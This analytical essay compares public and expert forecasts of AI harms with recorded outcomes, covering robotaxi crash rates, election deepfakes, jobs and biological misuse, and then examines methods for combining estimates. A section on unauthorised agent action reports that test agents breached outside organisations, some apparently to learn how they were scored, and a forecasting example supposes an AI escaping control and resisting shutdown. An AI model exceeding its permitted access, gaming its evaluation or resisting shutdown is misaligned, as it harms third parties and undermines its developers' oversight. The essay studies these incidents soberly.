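The public is more worried about AI than experts are, but not because it expects faster progress. In the panel's spring 2026 survey, the median member of the public expected AI to manage eight-hour software tasks by 2037, while the median expert expected this by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that 42% of the public thought AI would have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 57.5% of experts.

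Conditional forecasts, which predict what will happen to society if AI reaches a particular level, could connect the two. METR (2025) worked with the institute on a small trial in which eight experts and ten superforecasters predicted the effects of several hypothetical test results. If AI later achieves one of those results, researchers can check whether the predicted effects followed. Forecasts of harm would need to predict something countable, such as money lost to AI-assisted fraud in a given year, and someone would have to count it the same way before and after AI achieves the result.

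Forecasts of extinction are harder to score because nobody can wait for the outcome. The Forecasting Research Institute therefore brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. Together, they looked for events that could happen by 2030 and would most change their estimates.

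Suppose a sceptic puts existential risk at 0.12%, and gives a 10% chance that by 2030 an AI system will escape its developers' control and resist attempts to shut it down. She says her estimate of existential risk would rise to 0.84% if this happened and fall to 0.04% if it didn't, which is consistent with her current estimate (0.1 × 0.84% + 0.9 × 0.04% = 0.12%). Her estimate after an escape would be seven times as high, but still far below the worried group's 20%.

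## Feared harms compared with recorded harms

Some harms people fear from AI have had time to appear. Driverless taxis have covered tens of millions of miles, and American political campaigns have spent at least $187 million on advertisements made with AI. Records like these can show whether a fear was exaggerated, which opinion surveys can't. But the records have gaps and usually cover something narrower than what people feared.

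### Self-driving cars

The American Automobile Association (AAA) regularly asks US drivers whether they would be afraid to ride in a fully self-driving car. The share who said yes rose from 55% in 2022 to 68% in 2023, then fell to 66% in 2024, according to Telematics Wire's *Most Americans remain skeptical of autonomous vehicles*. In the next survey, 61% were afraid, 26% were unsure and 13% would trust the car, InsideEVs reports. Pew Research Center's *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car* (2026) found that 71% of adults would be uncomfortable riding in one. In the German comparison described earlier, AI academics rated the risk of AI that drives cars much lower than the public did, at −11 compared with 36.

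Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, examined how often automated cars crash. American regulators require companies to report these crashes, and the researchers began with 1,692 reports from July 2021 to December 2024. After removing duplicates, they had 977 incidents, of which 736 were real crashes on public roads with the automation engaged and a usable description. Many were trivial, such as scratched bumpers, which companies must report but most people wouldn't report to the police. So they read every description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash if the car had no expensive sensors and didn't carry a well-known company's name. Only 159 crashes met this test, including the doubtful cases.

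Of these, 64 involved Waymo cars with no human driver. Only Waymo published enough mileage data for the researchers to work out a crash rate. They compared it with the rate for human drivers in the same areas and years, leaving out motorways.

| | Waymo without a driver | Human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Miles driven | About 50 million | About 222 billion |
| Crashes per million miles | 1.28 | 4.06 |
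| Injury crashes per million miles | 0.28 | 1.49 |
| Involvements in fatal crashes | 0 | 4,895 |

Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower (95% confidence interval: 60% to 75% lower), a difference very unlikely to be due to chance alone. This result comes from an independent study that had not yet passed peer review. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) is peer-reviewed but comes from Waymo itself. It covers 56.7 million miles and also found fewer crashes, including 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at junctions.

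The figures cover too few miles to show much about deaths. At the human rate, 50 million miles would produce about 1.1 fatal crashes (4,895 ÷ 222 billion × 50 million), so a fleet exactly as deadly as human drivers would have had about a one in three chance of recording none. The injury figures also make Waymo look slightly safer than it is, because 31 of its 64 crashed cars had nobody inside to hurt. In Austin, Waymo's crash rate was slightly higher than that of human drivers, though it had driven too little there for this to mean much.

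Someone who thought a Waymo taxi was as likely to crash per mile as a car with a human driver would have a misperception factor for crashes of about 3 (4.06 ÷ 1.28). Many people who fear self-driving cars presumably think they are more dangerous than human-driven cars, so the public has probably overestimated the risk of Waymo's cars in the cities studied.

I say only "probably" because AAA asks people about fear, not crash rates. Marketplace's *Americans are warming up to the idea of autonomous vehicles, survey finds* (2026) describes an industry survey in which 64% of people who had never ridden in a robotaxi wanted an autonomous car to be "significantly safer" than a human driver. Someone with that standard could know the crash rates and still hesitate. AAA's question also covers every company's cars. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, and in 2023 a car from Cruise, a former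 rival of Waymo, dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. Without mileage figures, we can't tell whether Cruise's cars were safer than human drivers.

Fear of self-driving cars doesn't seem to have followed their crash record very closely. A 2017 study found a 64% lower crash rate for Google's cars, the forerunners of Waymo's, and a 2024 study found a 55% lower rate for Waymo. Yet AAA Foundation's *Trends in U.S. Drivers' Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026) reports that drivers became less comfortable with robotaxis from 2019 to 2025, while they came to trust systems that only assist a human driver.

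Riding in a driverless car changes minds more effectively. In the industry survey, 83% of those who had tried one had a better opinion of the technology afterwards. But one smooth ride is poor evidence of safety, as are a few good answers from a chatbot.

### Deception in elections

In January 2024, the World Economic Forum ranked misinformation and disinformation as the world's biggest short-term risk and warned that AI was making the problem worse (Heading, 2024). Extreme weather came second. The ranking came from 1,490 experts in academia, business, government and civil society, according to the think tank IISD. Presumably few of them specialised in AI or elections.

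Other experts expected much less trouble. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan had argued that AI makes false content easier to produce but no easier to spread, which is the hard part. Their *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, tested this against all 78 uses of AI that the magazine WIRED had collected from elections around the world in 2024.

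In 39 of the 78 cases, they found no intent to deceive. One Californian candidate with laryngitis, for example, openly used a clone of his own voice to speak to voters. For each of the other 39, they estimated the cost of making something similar without AI, by hiring an actor or a video editor, and no estimate exceeded a few hundred dollars. They also cite a count of false claims about the 2024 US election in which "cheap fakes", such as slowed-down or misleadingly edited videos, were seven times as common as AI-generated content.

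The most famous deepfake of that election was a phone call in which a cloned voice of President Biden asked people in New Hampshire not to vote. According to PolitiFact, it took 20 minutes and $1 to make. An impersonator would have charged more, but a campaign that can afford thousands of calls can afford that too. PolitiFact also quotes the security expert Bruce Schneier as saying that AI did not drive two of the biggest falsehoods of the campaign's last weeks, about people eating pets and about hurricane relief.

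Kapoor and Narayanan were assessing their own prediction, and they classified each case by judging what its maker intended. A count of deepfakes also doesn't measure how many votes the fakes changed, since one convincing fake could matter more than 77 weak ones. The review is good evidence that AI fakes were rarer and less necessary than many people had feared, but weaker evidence that they had no effect.

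The American midterm elections of November 2026 were a harder test, because campaigns used far more AI. Spending on AI-generated advertisements rose from about $50,000 in 2024 to more than $187 million, according to CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway*. Warnings continued, including The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats to the 2026 Midterms* (2026), published a month before the vote. In a poll cited in KPBS's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026), 61% of Americans were concerned that deepfakes had affected the election. Republicans were more concerned than Democrats (66% against 58%), although more than 90% of the spending on AI advertisements supported Republican candidates.

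Many of those candidates lost, and the strategists whom KPBS interviewed concluded that the advertisements hadn't swayed voters. In Texas, Ken Paxton's campaign attacked James Talarico with several deepfakes, and Talarico won. But a lost election is poor evidence that an advertisement failed, because it could have moved 1% of voters in a race that the candidate lost by six points. Earlier in the year, an advertisement supporting Paxton showed his Republican rival John Cornyn dancing with a Democrat. Paxton won that contest, but his win doesn't show that the advertisement worked. To measure the effect, researchers would have to show the advertisements to some voters chosen at random and not to others.

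Some strategists also thought the advertisements were too absurd to persuade anyone, and a Texan programmer remembered thinking "this is so clearly fake". But the AI advertisements that people can name are bound to look clumsier than the full set, since nobody remembers being fooled by a fake they took for a real video. The $187 million figure has a similar gap because the Wesleyan Media Project, which produced it, found AI advertisements by following news reports, searching for disclaimers and looking for signs of AI in the pictures. In *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion*, the project's co-director, Michael Franz, says this catches obvious deepfakes but misses subtler uses.

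Foreign governments had little visible success. CNA describes three groups of accounts linked to China that drew attention mostly from within their own circles, and a Russian operation that made more than 150,000 posts while targeting elections in three countries. Kapoor and Narayanan had correctly predicted that producing a lot of content would not guarantee an audience.

People worried less about chatbots accidentally giving voters wrong information. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) describes an audit in which most chatbot answers about when, where and how to vote were right about 92 to 95% of the time, with lower accuracy in Spanish. It also cites a survey in which 8% of US adults had used a chatbot for information about the election, or 800 out of every 10,000. If each of those 800 asked one question about when, where or how to vote, between 40 and 64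 would get a wrong answer. Nobody knows how many people missed a deadline or went to the wrong polling place as a result.

Experts who expected deepfakes to flood the 2024 elections overestimated how common they would be. The Forum's ranking covered all misinformation, whether or not it was made with AI, so counting deepfakes cannot show whether misinformation did more damage than extreme weather. The ranking's two-year period also ended before the midterms. It is not known whether the 61% were wrong, because nobody has measured the effect they were concerned about.

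### Jobs

Pew's surveys found that 56% of the public and 25% of AI experts were highly concerned about job losses. By 2026, 71% of the public expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over 20 years. KPBS's *UCSD study reveals public remains skeptical about driverless vehicles on safety and economics* (2026) describes a study in which about 85% of American participants thought driverless cars would lead to job losses. The people most willing to ride in the cars were more likely to expect this, so the fear is not limited to people who dislike the technology.

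AI has not caused the mass unemployment that some people expected by now, but those who expected no effect at all may also be wrong. *No Widespread Displacement...* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers.

A 19% gap can arise whether or not exposed jobs disappear, so it does not mean that 19% of these young workers lost their jobs. Suppose employers start with 100 young workers in exposed jobs and 100 in other jobs. The gap is 19% if the exposed group shrinks to 81 while the other stays at 100, but also if the exposed group stays at 100 while the other grows to 123. In the second case no job has disappeared, although young people who wanted the exposed jobs have missed out on growth that others enjoyed. Causes other than AI could also widen the gap, such as exposed industries having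 hired too many people a few years earlier.

A loss of this kind could easily go unnoticed in national figures. If the affected workers held 2% of all jobs (an invented figure) and a fifth of those jobs vanished, total employment would fall by 0.4%, which is small enough to be mistaken for a normal economic fluctuation.

Most of the public's forecast can't be checked yet, because it covers 20 years and few of them have passed. The experts' answer is even harder to score, because an expert who isn't "very concerned" might expect few job losses, or might expect many losses and plenty of new jobs. The record doesn't yet show which group is closer to the truth.

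### Biological misuse

Many people fear that AI will help someone without scientific training to make a biological weapon. Pollsters seldom ask the public about this risk by itself. The closest evidence is that the American voters described earlier ranked deliberate misuse, including terrorist attacks with AI weapons, higher among the risks than AI researchers did. The Delphi study combined weapons with cyberattacks, so its figure is not specific to biological weapons either.

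In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts how AI might change the risk of a human-caused epidemic. They expected the risk to rise if AI systems reached certain levels of skill in biology. Because this is a conditional forecast about a rare event, a few years without such an epidemic can't refute it.

Hong and colleagues (2026) tested one link in the chain with a randomised trial. They had 153 novices attempt laboratory work with or without AI, and found no significant difference on the main outcome. Randomisation should have made the groups similar in other ways, and the participants did the work instead of answering questions about it. The trial is therefore much better evidence about what novices can do than a chatbot's score on a biology exam.

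But a trial of this size can miss a large effect if few people succeed. If each group had 76 people, and four succeeded without AI and eight with it, the success rate would be twice as high with AI. Yet a difference of four people often arises by chance, so the result would not be statistically significant. A finding of "no significant difference" is therefore stronger evidence against a dramatic improvement than against a moderate one.

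The models also date from mid-2025, and later ones may help more. Novices are only one group of concern. A trained biologist stuck on a single difficult step might gain more from AI than a beginner who struggles with every step, but one who already knows the answer might gain nothing.

Anyone who thought the chatbots of mid-2025 would turn beginners into competent laboratory workers overestimated them. The trial doesn't show that the institute's experts made that mistake, because they were estimating the chance of an epidemic, which also depends on whether anyone tries to start one and whether others stop them. If the public or the experts are wrong about the risk, it isn't known whether they overestimate or underestimate it.

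### AI agents that acted without authorisation

For years, AI systems that broke into other people's computers on their own appeared mostly in arguments and fiction. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part, apparently to find out how the test was scored. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during tests that it had set up wrongly (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026).

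The surveys described so far included no question about how likely a laboratory's own agents were to break into another organisation by a given date, so they provide no forecast to compare with these events. The Delphi panel estimated the chance of catastrophes, but the harm reported from these incidents is far smaller.

The laboratories' actions are more revealing than any survey. Their engineers ran the tests believing that the agents could not reach outside systems, and would hardly have done so if they had expected a break-in. On this narrow point, some of the world's best-informed experts underestimated a risk they were in charge of. This counts against the view that the people closest to a technology judge it best, and it fits engineers' tendency to trust systems they feel they control.

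These polls don't show that the public predicted the incidents. In the ABC poll, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computers, but that poll took place in October 2026, after the incidents had been in the news for weeks. Most Americans told CBS News that they worried about AI harming people on its own, but that worry is too vague to score as a prediction.

The incidents also bear on the claim, accepted by some experts in Field's survey, that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly. The ability to turn it off is of little use until someone knows about the behaviour. OpenAI did move to contain its agents, but the attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and by OpenAI's own account the company did not find that its agents were probably responsible until 20 July.

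### What incident records leave out

Incident records can overcount some harms and undercount others. The raw reports of crashes by automated cars contain more than ten times as many entries as the 159 crashes that Teoh and colleagues thought a reasonable person might report. Crashes by human drivers, by contrast, are underreported. More than half of American crashes in 2019 were never reported to the police, including about a third of those that injured someone. Comparing the two sets of raw records would therefore make automated cars look far worse than they are.

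Lists of deepfakes have similar faults. WIRED's had 78 entries and the German Marshall Fund's had 133, partly because the second covered a longer period. WIRED's also included a video of a hired actor that someone had mistaken for AI-generated footage. Lists may miss other cases because victims keep quiet. The political scientist Chong Ja Ian told CNA that people targeted by foreign campaigns have an incentive not to publicise the fact. A company whose AI agents misbehave has the same incentive. Anthropic's models breached outside organisations in tests dating back to April, about three months before the company disclosed them.

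Some harms never become incidents. When an employer decides not to hire a graduate because AI can do the work, there is no event to report, and the graduate may never know. People can also lose trust without any single incident. Saifuddin Ahmed, who studies deepfakes, warned in CNA's report that fakes let people dismiss real evidence as invented, and that election results can't show this gradual loss of trust. A database built from news stories will therefore count vivid failures, which people also remember most easily, more fully than slow or scattered ones. The public's fears may match such a database, because both come from the same headlines.

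Even a complete list of harms shows only how many occurred. To estimate the risk, researchers must also know how many times the harm could have happened. Waymo's 64 crashes can be converted into a crash rate because the company publishes its mileage. Four organisations breached by AI agents would be alarming if there had been a thousand tests, but much less so if there had been ten million.

### When little harm follows a warning

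A warning can look foolish because people took it seriously and prevented the harm. After the fake Biden call, the consultant behind it faced a $6 million fine and 13 felony charges, and PolitiFact notes that nobody repeated it. Perhaps the punishment deterred others, or perhaps the call wasn't worth copying. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) gives some support to deterrence, as it found that political consultants, influencers and other creators tend to use AI openly or to promote someone, in order to limit the legal and reputational consequences.

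Precautions may have kept some recorded harms low. Waymo kept its driverless cars off motorways throughout the period that Teoh and colleagues studied, and Cruise stopped driverless operation in October 2023. The low crash rate comes from a cautious company under public scrutiny, and a careless one might have had more crashes. Before the midterms, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta set up teams to watch for harmful election content, although the government had cut back its own teams. Saifuddin thought it was too early to say whether such safeguards had worked.

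The claim that precautions prevented a feared harm needs its own evidence, because if precaution explained every harm that failed to appear, no fear would ever count as exaggerated. About 30 American states have laws on deepfakes in campaign advertisements, so researchers could check whether deceptive deepfakes are rarer there than in similar states without such laws. If they are equally rare in both, the laws probably did little to prevent them.

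### Why none of the five measures extinction risk

All five cases concern harms that leave survivors who can count them. Taxis make millions of trips and elections happen every two years, so researchers can compare rates and correct mistakes. They cannot do this for human extinction, which would happen only once and leave no survivors. The public exaggerated the danger of Waymo's cars, but this does not show that it also exaggerates the danger of extinction, since people can misjudge one risk without misjudging the other.

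The agents' break-ins are the recorded harms most relevant to extinction risk, because they show AI systems doing serious things that their developers had not authorised. If extinction required four independent steps, each with a 10% chance, the total risk would be 1 in 10,000. If the first step then happened, the risk would rise tenfold to 1 in 1,000, but that figure would still depend entirely on guesses about the other three steps, which no record has tested. Real steps would not be independent either, and nobody knows how many there are.

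### The five harms side by side

| Harm | What the public feared | What experts expected | What the record shows | Public's error | Experts' error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-driving cars | 61% of drivers afraid to ride in one | German AI academics saw much less risk than the public | Waymo's crash rate 68% below that of human drivers; too few miles to judge deaths | Probably too high for Waymo; unknown for other companies | Academics' lower rating fits Waymo's record; size of error unknown |
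| Election deception | 61% concerned that deepfakes affected the 2026 midterms | Misinformation ranked as the top two-year risk; some experts expected little from AI | Half of 78 uses of AI in 2024 not deceptive; effect on votes in 2026 not measured | Unknown | Too high among those who expected a flood of deepfakes in 2024; unknown for the ranking |
| Job losses | 56% highly concerned | 25% highly concerned | No widespread displacement; a 19% employment gap for young workers in exposed jobs | Unknown, because the forecast covers 20 years | Unknown |
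| Biological misuse | Voters ranked deliberate misuse higher than AI researchers did | Higher risk of an epidemic if AI gained certain skills | No significant help to novices from mid-2025 models in a trial of 153 people | Unknown | Unknown |
| Unauthorised action by AI agents | General worry about AI acting on its own | No dated forecast to score; laboratories trusted their test set-ups | Agents from two laboratories breached outside organisations in 2026 | Unknown | Too low among the laboratories that ran the tests |

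## Whether opposite errors cancel when judgements are combined

When lay people and experts err in opposite directions about a risk, averaging their estimates can cancel the errors. But this requires giving each group the right weight, and nobody can work out the weights without already knowing a good deal about the true size of the risk. This is harder with several risks, because weights that work for one can fail for another. Governments also seldom average people's estimates.

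### Bias, shared error and noise

Yaniv (2012) describes an estimate as the sum of the truth, a constant bias and a random error. To compare two groups, it helps to split the bias into a part that belongs to one group and a part that everyone shares:

estimate = truth + group bias + shared error + noise

Suppose AI-assisted fraud will cost $10 billion this year. Everyone relies on the same police figures, which miss some losses and so lower every estimate by $2 billion. Alarming news stories raise the public's estimates by $9 billion, while experts' trust in their own safeguards lowers theirs by $3 billion. One member of the public also misremembers a figure, which adds $4 billion, so she estimates $21 billion (10 − 2 + 9 + 4).

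Her last $4 billion is noise, which averages out over thousands of answers. The public's average is then $17 billion and the experts' is $5 billion.

Slides by the social scientist Scott Page give a formula for the expected squared error of a group's average:

B² + Var/n + Cov × (n − 1)/n

Here B is the group's bias, n is the number of people, Var is the variance of their individual errors, and Cov is the covariance, which measures how much people's errors tend to go the same way on a given question. If B is 3, Var is 100 and Cov is 20, the expected squared error is 109 for one person, 37 for the average of ten people, and about 29.1 for the average of a thousand. Adding more people can't bring it below 29.

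When people copy each other, the covariance of their errors rises. *The Social Psychology of the Wisdom of Crowds* says Asch's experiments in the 1950s left the impression that people conform too readily for groups to judge well. It also notes that independent errors are more likely to fall on both sides of the truth. If the public takes its view of extinction risk from a few well-known scientists, as Neri and Cozman's study of Twitter suggests, combining the public's judgements with those scientists' partly counts the same opinion twice.

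### The weight at which two biases cancel

Let w be the public's share of influence over a combined estimate, so that the experts' share is 1 − w. Call the lay bias b_L, which is above zero, and the expert bias b_E, which is below zero. The combined bias is w × b_L + (1 − w) × b_E, and this equals zero only if

w = |b_E| / (b_L + |b_E|)

In the fraud example, the public's weight w is 3 / (9 + 3), or 25%. The group with the larger bias gets the smaller weight, and equal weights cancel the biases only when they are the same size. At 25%, the combined estimate is 0.25 × 17 + 0.75 × 5 = $8 billion. The group biases have cancelled, but the shared error of $2 billion remains. Reaching $10 billion would require giving the public a weight of about 42%, so that some of its exaggeration made up for the losses missing from the police figures.

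A survey can't reveal the right weight, because it gives only the two averages, $17 billion and $5 billion.

| True cost of the fraud | Weight on the public that gives the right answer |
|---|---|
| $6 billion | 8% |
| $10 billion | 42% |
| $16 billion | 92% |
| $20 billion | None, because both groups are too low |

The choice of weights therefore determines the answer. Anyone who wants to balance public fear against expert calm has to explain why the weights should be 50:50 rather than 10:90, and any good reason will be evidence about the risk itself.

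Researchers could get some of that evidence from past questions. The formula depends only on the ratio of the two biases, so if the public had usually overestimated by three times as much as experts underestimated, it would be sensible to give the public's estimate a 25% weight on the next question of the same kind. This could work for yearly fraud losses, provided the ratio stays fairly stable, but not for AI catastrophes, which have no past cases.

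The British COVID-19 survey by Recchia and colleagues suggests that the ratio may not be stable. The expert and public medians fell on opposite sides of the outcome on only one of the four questions, the UK's fatality rate, where a weighted average would have matched the outcome with about 8% of the weight on the public. On the other three questions, both groups erred in the same direction, so no weighted average of their medians could have matched the outcome.

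Public judgements don't always deserve less weight than expert ones. According to *Metawisdom of the Crowd* (2023), American households predicted the 2021–2022 surge in inflation while central bankers and other experts played down the possibility. Households' average expectation also has a good record of predicting changes in the inflation rate, which suggests they weren't right just by always expecting high inflation.

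### Why "four times too high" and "four times too low" may not cancel

If the public overestimates a harm by the same factor that experts underestimate it, the arithmetic mean of their estimates is still too high. Suppose the true harm is 10, and the misperception factor is 4 for the public and 0.25 for experts. The public then estimates the harm at 40 and the experts at 2.5. The mean is 21.25, more than twice the true harm, because the public's estimate is 30 too high and the experts' is only 7.5 too low.

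The geometric mean of two numbers is the square root of their product, and here it is √(40 × 2.5) = 10, the correct value. The errors cancel because the public's estimate is four times the true value and the experts' estimate is a quarter of it. The arithmetic mean is a large overestimate because the public's estimate is 30 too high and the experts' is only 7.5 too low. People who split the difference between two proposed budgets are using the arithmetic mean, and they would have to give the public's figure a weight of 20% instead of 50% for the errors to cancel.

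Now add a second harm whose true size is 100. The public says 50 and the experts say 25.

| | First harm | Second harm | Total | First harm's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 10 | 100 | 110 | 9% |
| Public | 40 | 50 | 90 | 44% |
| Experts | 2.5 | 25 | 27.5 | 9% |
| Arithmetic mean | 21.25 | 37.5 | 58.75 | 36% |
| Geometric mean | 10 | 35.4 | 45.4 | 22% |

The geometric mean is still correct for the first harm, but for the second it is only about a third of the true value. Both groups underestimate the second harm, so any average of their estimates lies between 25 and 50. The arithmetic mean is too high for the first harm and far too low for the second.

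The experts get the proportions right but the total wrong, while the public comes much closer to the correct total but divides it badly. Averaging the two improves on the experts' total but makes their division less accurate. Splitting the public's total in the experts' proportions would be better, and gives 8.2 and 81.8. Relying on this method would require evidence that experts rank these harms well even when they misjudge the level.

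A combined total can also be correct when the ranking is wrong. Suppose the true sizes of two harms are 10 and 100, and a committee estimates them at 60 and 50. Its total of 110 is correct, but it ranks the smaller harm first. A government that used these estimates to divide $110 million would spend $60 million on the smaller harm instead of $10 million, and $50 million on the larger one instead of $100 million.

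### When an average beats the people in it

Page's diversity prediction theorem relates the error of an average to the errors of the people in it:

squared error of the average = average squared error − variance of the estimates

Suppose the truth is 10. One pair of people guesses 16 and 6, and another pair guesses 6 and 4.

| | Guesses of 16 and 6 | Guesses of 6 and 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Average squared error | 26 | 26 |
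| Variance | 25 | 1 |
| Squared error of the average | 1 | 25 |

The individuals are equally inaccurate in both pairs, but the first pair's average is very accurate because one guess is too high and the other too low.

Larrick and Soll (2006), in *Intuitions About Combining Opinions*, use the term "bracketing" for cases where two estimates fall on different sides of the truth. When this happens, the average of the estimates must have a smaller error than the two judges have on average. In both pairs above, the individual estimates miss the truth by 5 on average. Averaging reduces the error to 1 in the first pair, which brackets the truth, but leaves it at 5 in the second, where both estimates fall on the same side. Larrick and Soll's experiments found that many people wrongly believe an average can be no more accurate than a typical judge. This mistake became less common when bracketing was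 easier to see.

*The Robustness of the Diversity Prediction Theorem I* (2023) explains that the average answer does better than one picked at random under many measures of distance from the truth, not just squared error, which gives the neat equation above.

Page draws too much from the theorem when he argues in *Making the Difference* that diversity matters just as much as accuracy when people make predictions. The equation gives the two terms equal weight, but changing an estimate usually changes both. If the person who guessed 16 says 30 instead, the variance rises from 25 to 144, and the squared error of the average rises from 1 to 64. Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, gives a similar case in which diversity more than triples and the squared error grows more than fortyfold. A crowd can also disagree widely and still be wrong if nearly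 all its members guess too high or nearly all guess too low. Romaniega criticises a lecture in which Page said that a crowd goes badly wrong only when its members think alike, but adds that Page has explained the point correctly elsewhere.

As *Wisdom of crowds* (2020) stresses, the theorem guarantees only that the average estimate is no worse than the individual estimates are on average. It may still be worse than the best individual estimate. When the public says 40, the experts say 2.5 and the truth is 10, the arithmetic mean is off by 11.25 and the experts alone are off by 7.5. *Collective Error = Average Individual Error*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the theorem does not give each person a reason to defer to the majority. This seems right, because someone with good evidence that the others share a bias would make their estimate worse by moving towards them.

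Too few questions about AI have been scored to tell how often expert and public estimates fall on opposite sides of the truth. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, taking the median improved accuracy, but combining superforecasters' forecasts with experts' could not have corrected an error that both groups made, such as underestimating AI progress.

### Mean, median or geometric mean

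In the earlier example, nine experts give an AI catastrophe a 2% chance and a tenth gives it 90%. Their arithmetic mean is 10.8%, but the median is 2% and the geometric mean is 2.9%. All three are reasonable summaries of the same answers, but a government that multiplied them by the size of the harm would get very different estimates of the expected harm.

The arithmetic mean makes sense if each expert holds a different theory of how AI will develop and all ten theories are equally likely to be true. There is then a 9 in 10 chance that the risk is 2% and a 1 in 10 chance that it is 90%, which gives an overall risk of 10.8%. Excluding the tenth expert's estimate would leave out most of the expected harm.

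The median is safer if the 90% may be a slip or a misreading of the question, because a single extreme answer barely moves it. The median also helps when the truth lies near the end of a scale. The economist Donald Wittman makes this point in *Reply to Caplan* (2005) about a survey in which Americans thought, on average, that foreign aid took 10% of the federal budget, when the true figure was 1%. Guesses can't go below zero but can go as high as 100%, so even errors that are as often low as high will push the mean up. The same applies to small probabilities. If 90 people correctly give a disaster a 1% chance and ten careless people say 50%, the mean is 5.9% and the median is 1%. The mean can therefore suggest that the public is alarmed when most people are not.

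The median ignores how far the extreme answers are from the rest. If one expert on a panel of ten gives an extreme answer because they have seen secret test results that the other nine haven't, the median barely reflects the panel's most important opinion.

The geometric mean suits cases where people tend to be wrong by a factor, such as when one person gives a tenth of the true probability and another gives ten times the true probability. But a single answer of 0% makes the result 0%. The geometric means for an event and its opposite also may not add up to 100%. In the example, they are 2.9% for a catastrophe and 78% for no catastrophe. Scaling both up so that they add up to 100% gives 3.6% for a catastrophe, which is also the probability given by the geometric mean of the experts' odds.

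The choice of rule matters most when people disagree by large factors, as they do about extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute's worried group gave 20%, and its sceptical group gave 0.12%. The arithmetic mean of these estimates is about 10%, and the geometric mean is about 1.5%. No rule can show which group is closer to the truth, and none removes an error that both groups share. Kao, Berdahl and colleagues (2018), in *Counteracting estimation bias and social influence to improve the wisdom of crowds*, look for ways to correct pooled estimates, but any correction for bias needs evidence of which way people tend to err.

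### The "miracle of aggregation"

The claim that errors cancel also appears in democratic theory. Most voters know little about policy, but if their mistakes are random, an electorate of millions should behave as if fully informed. The economist Bryan Caplan sets out this argument in his lecture notes, *Systematic Bias Versus the Miracle of Aggregation*, and credits the phrase "miracle of aggregation" to a 1990 chapter by Philip Converse.

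Suppose a million people vote on whether to require safety tests for AI, and the tests are a good idea. Only 20,000 voters (2%) understand the issue, and they all vote yes. The other 980,000 choose at random, so about 490,000 of them vote yes. The total is about 510,000, and chance will rarely move it by more than 1,000 votes, so yes is almost certain to win.

The result depends on the guesses splitting evenly. If 52% of uninformed voters vote against the tests, only 470,400 of them vote yes, and the tests lose with about 490,000 yes votes in total.

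In *The Myth of the Rational Voter* (Cato Unbound, 2006), Caplan argues that voters usually "gravitate to the same mistakes", so their errors compound instead of cancelling. In one survey he cites, 41% of Americans named foreign aid as one of the two largest areas of the federal budget, while 14% named Social Security, the state pension scheme. In another, 47% of non-economists said that too many immigrants were a major reason the economy was not doing better, while 80% of economists said this was not a reason at all. Controlling for income, job security, gender and race reduced the overall gap between economists and the public only slightly.

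In a majority vote, a small bias can compound as more people take part until a wrong result is nearly certain, whereas in an average it stays small however many people take part. If each of 1,001 independent voters has a 49% chance of being right, the majority is right about 26% of the time. With 10,001 such voters, the figure falls to about 2%.

In 2005, Wittman answered an earlier version of Caplan's case. He pointed out the problem with averages near the end of a scale, and also argued that some false beliefs do no harm. A voter who opposes foreign aid on principle would oppose it whether it took 1% of the budget or 10%, so she has little reason to find out the real figure. Some opponents of AI may be in the same position. But this argument doesn't apply when a government is deciding how much to spend on each of several risks, because the amounts then matter. The point about averages also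 doesn't explain the 41%, because that survey asked people to name the largest programmes, and random guesses would have named foreign aid and Social Security about equally often.

Wittman also doubted that experts are a fair standard, because free trade harms some voters, who can reasonably oppose it even if nearly all economists support it. The philosopher David Estlund argued that political questions are moral as well as factual, and that experts differ from the public in race, class and religion as well as in knowledge. In *Reply to My Critics* (Cato Unbound, 2006), Caplan answered that his statistics controlled for most such differences. He added that none of his three critics in that exchange had claimed that voters' errors cancel, but conceded that the miracle of aggregation probably works on plenty of questions where errors are random.

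This dispute over experts matters more for AI than for foreign aid. Caplan treats a gap between experts and the public as a sign that the public is wrong, because experts are more likely to know the answer. Anyone can look up the size of a budget, but experts have had no feedback that would make their probabilities of an AI catastrophe reliable, and they may have a bias of their own. Caplan suggests giving educated voters more influence, which would lower w. That helps only if the experts' bias is smaller than the public's, or if the public had too much influence to begin with.

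The political theorist Hélène Landemore (2012) gives the most optimistic reply. In *Why the Many Are Smarter than the Few and Why It Matters*, she argues that people who consider different things tend to make opposite mistakes. If one voter judges a candidate on social policy and another on economic policy, one is more likely to be right where the other is wrong. She grants that majority rule amplifies any error that most citizens share. But she thinks the worst case requires people who are both inaccurate and alike, and that this is unlikely in a free society that encourages dissent.

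Romaniega's mathematics undermines the last step. If the true harm is 10 and people's estimates range from 30 to 90, the estimates differ widely but are all too high. Dissent helps when some people's estimates are too high and others' are too low, and a free society doesn't guarantee that.

Landemore's second argument is about discussion, which can correct an error that almost everyone shares. No choice of weights can do that. In the film *Twelve Angry Men*, a single juror doubts that the defendant is guilty, and the others come to agree with him after they examine the evidence together. An average of their first opinions would have led to a conviction. But Romaniega points out that the theorem behind this argument assumes that nobody ever makes the group's answer worse and that someone can always improve it. Jurors can sometimes check an argument against the evidence, but people discussing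 extinction often can't tell whether a persuasive new argument has moved them closer to the truth or further away.

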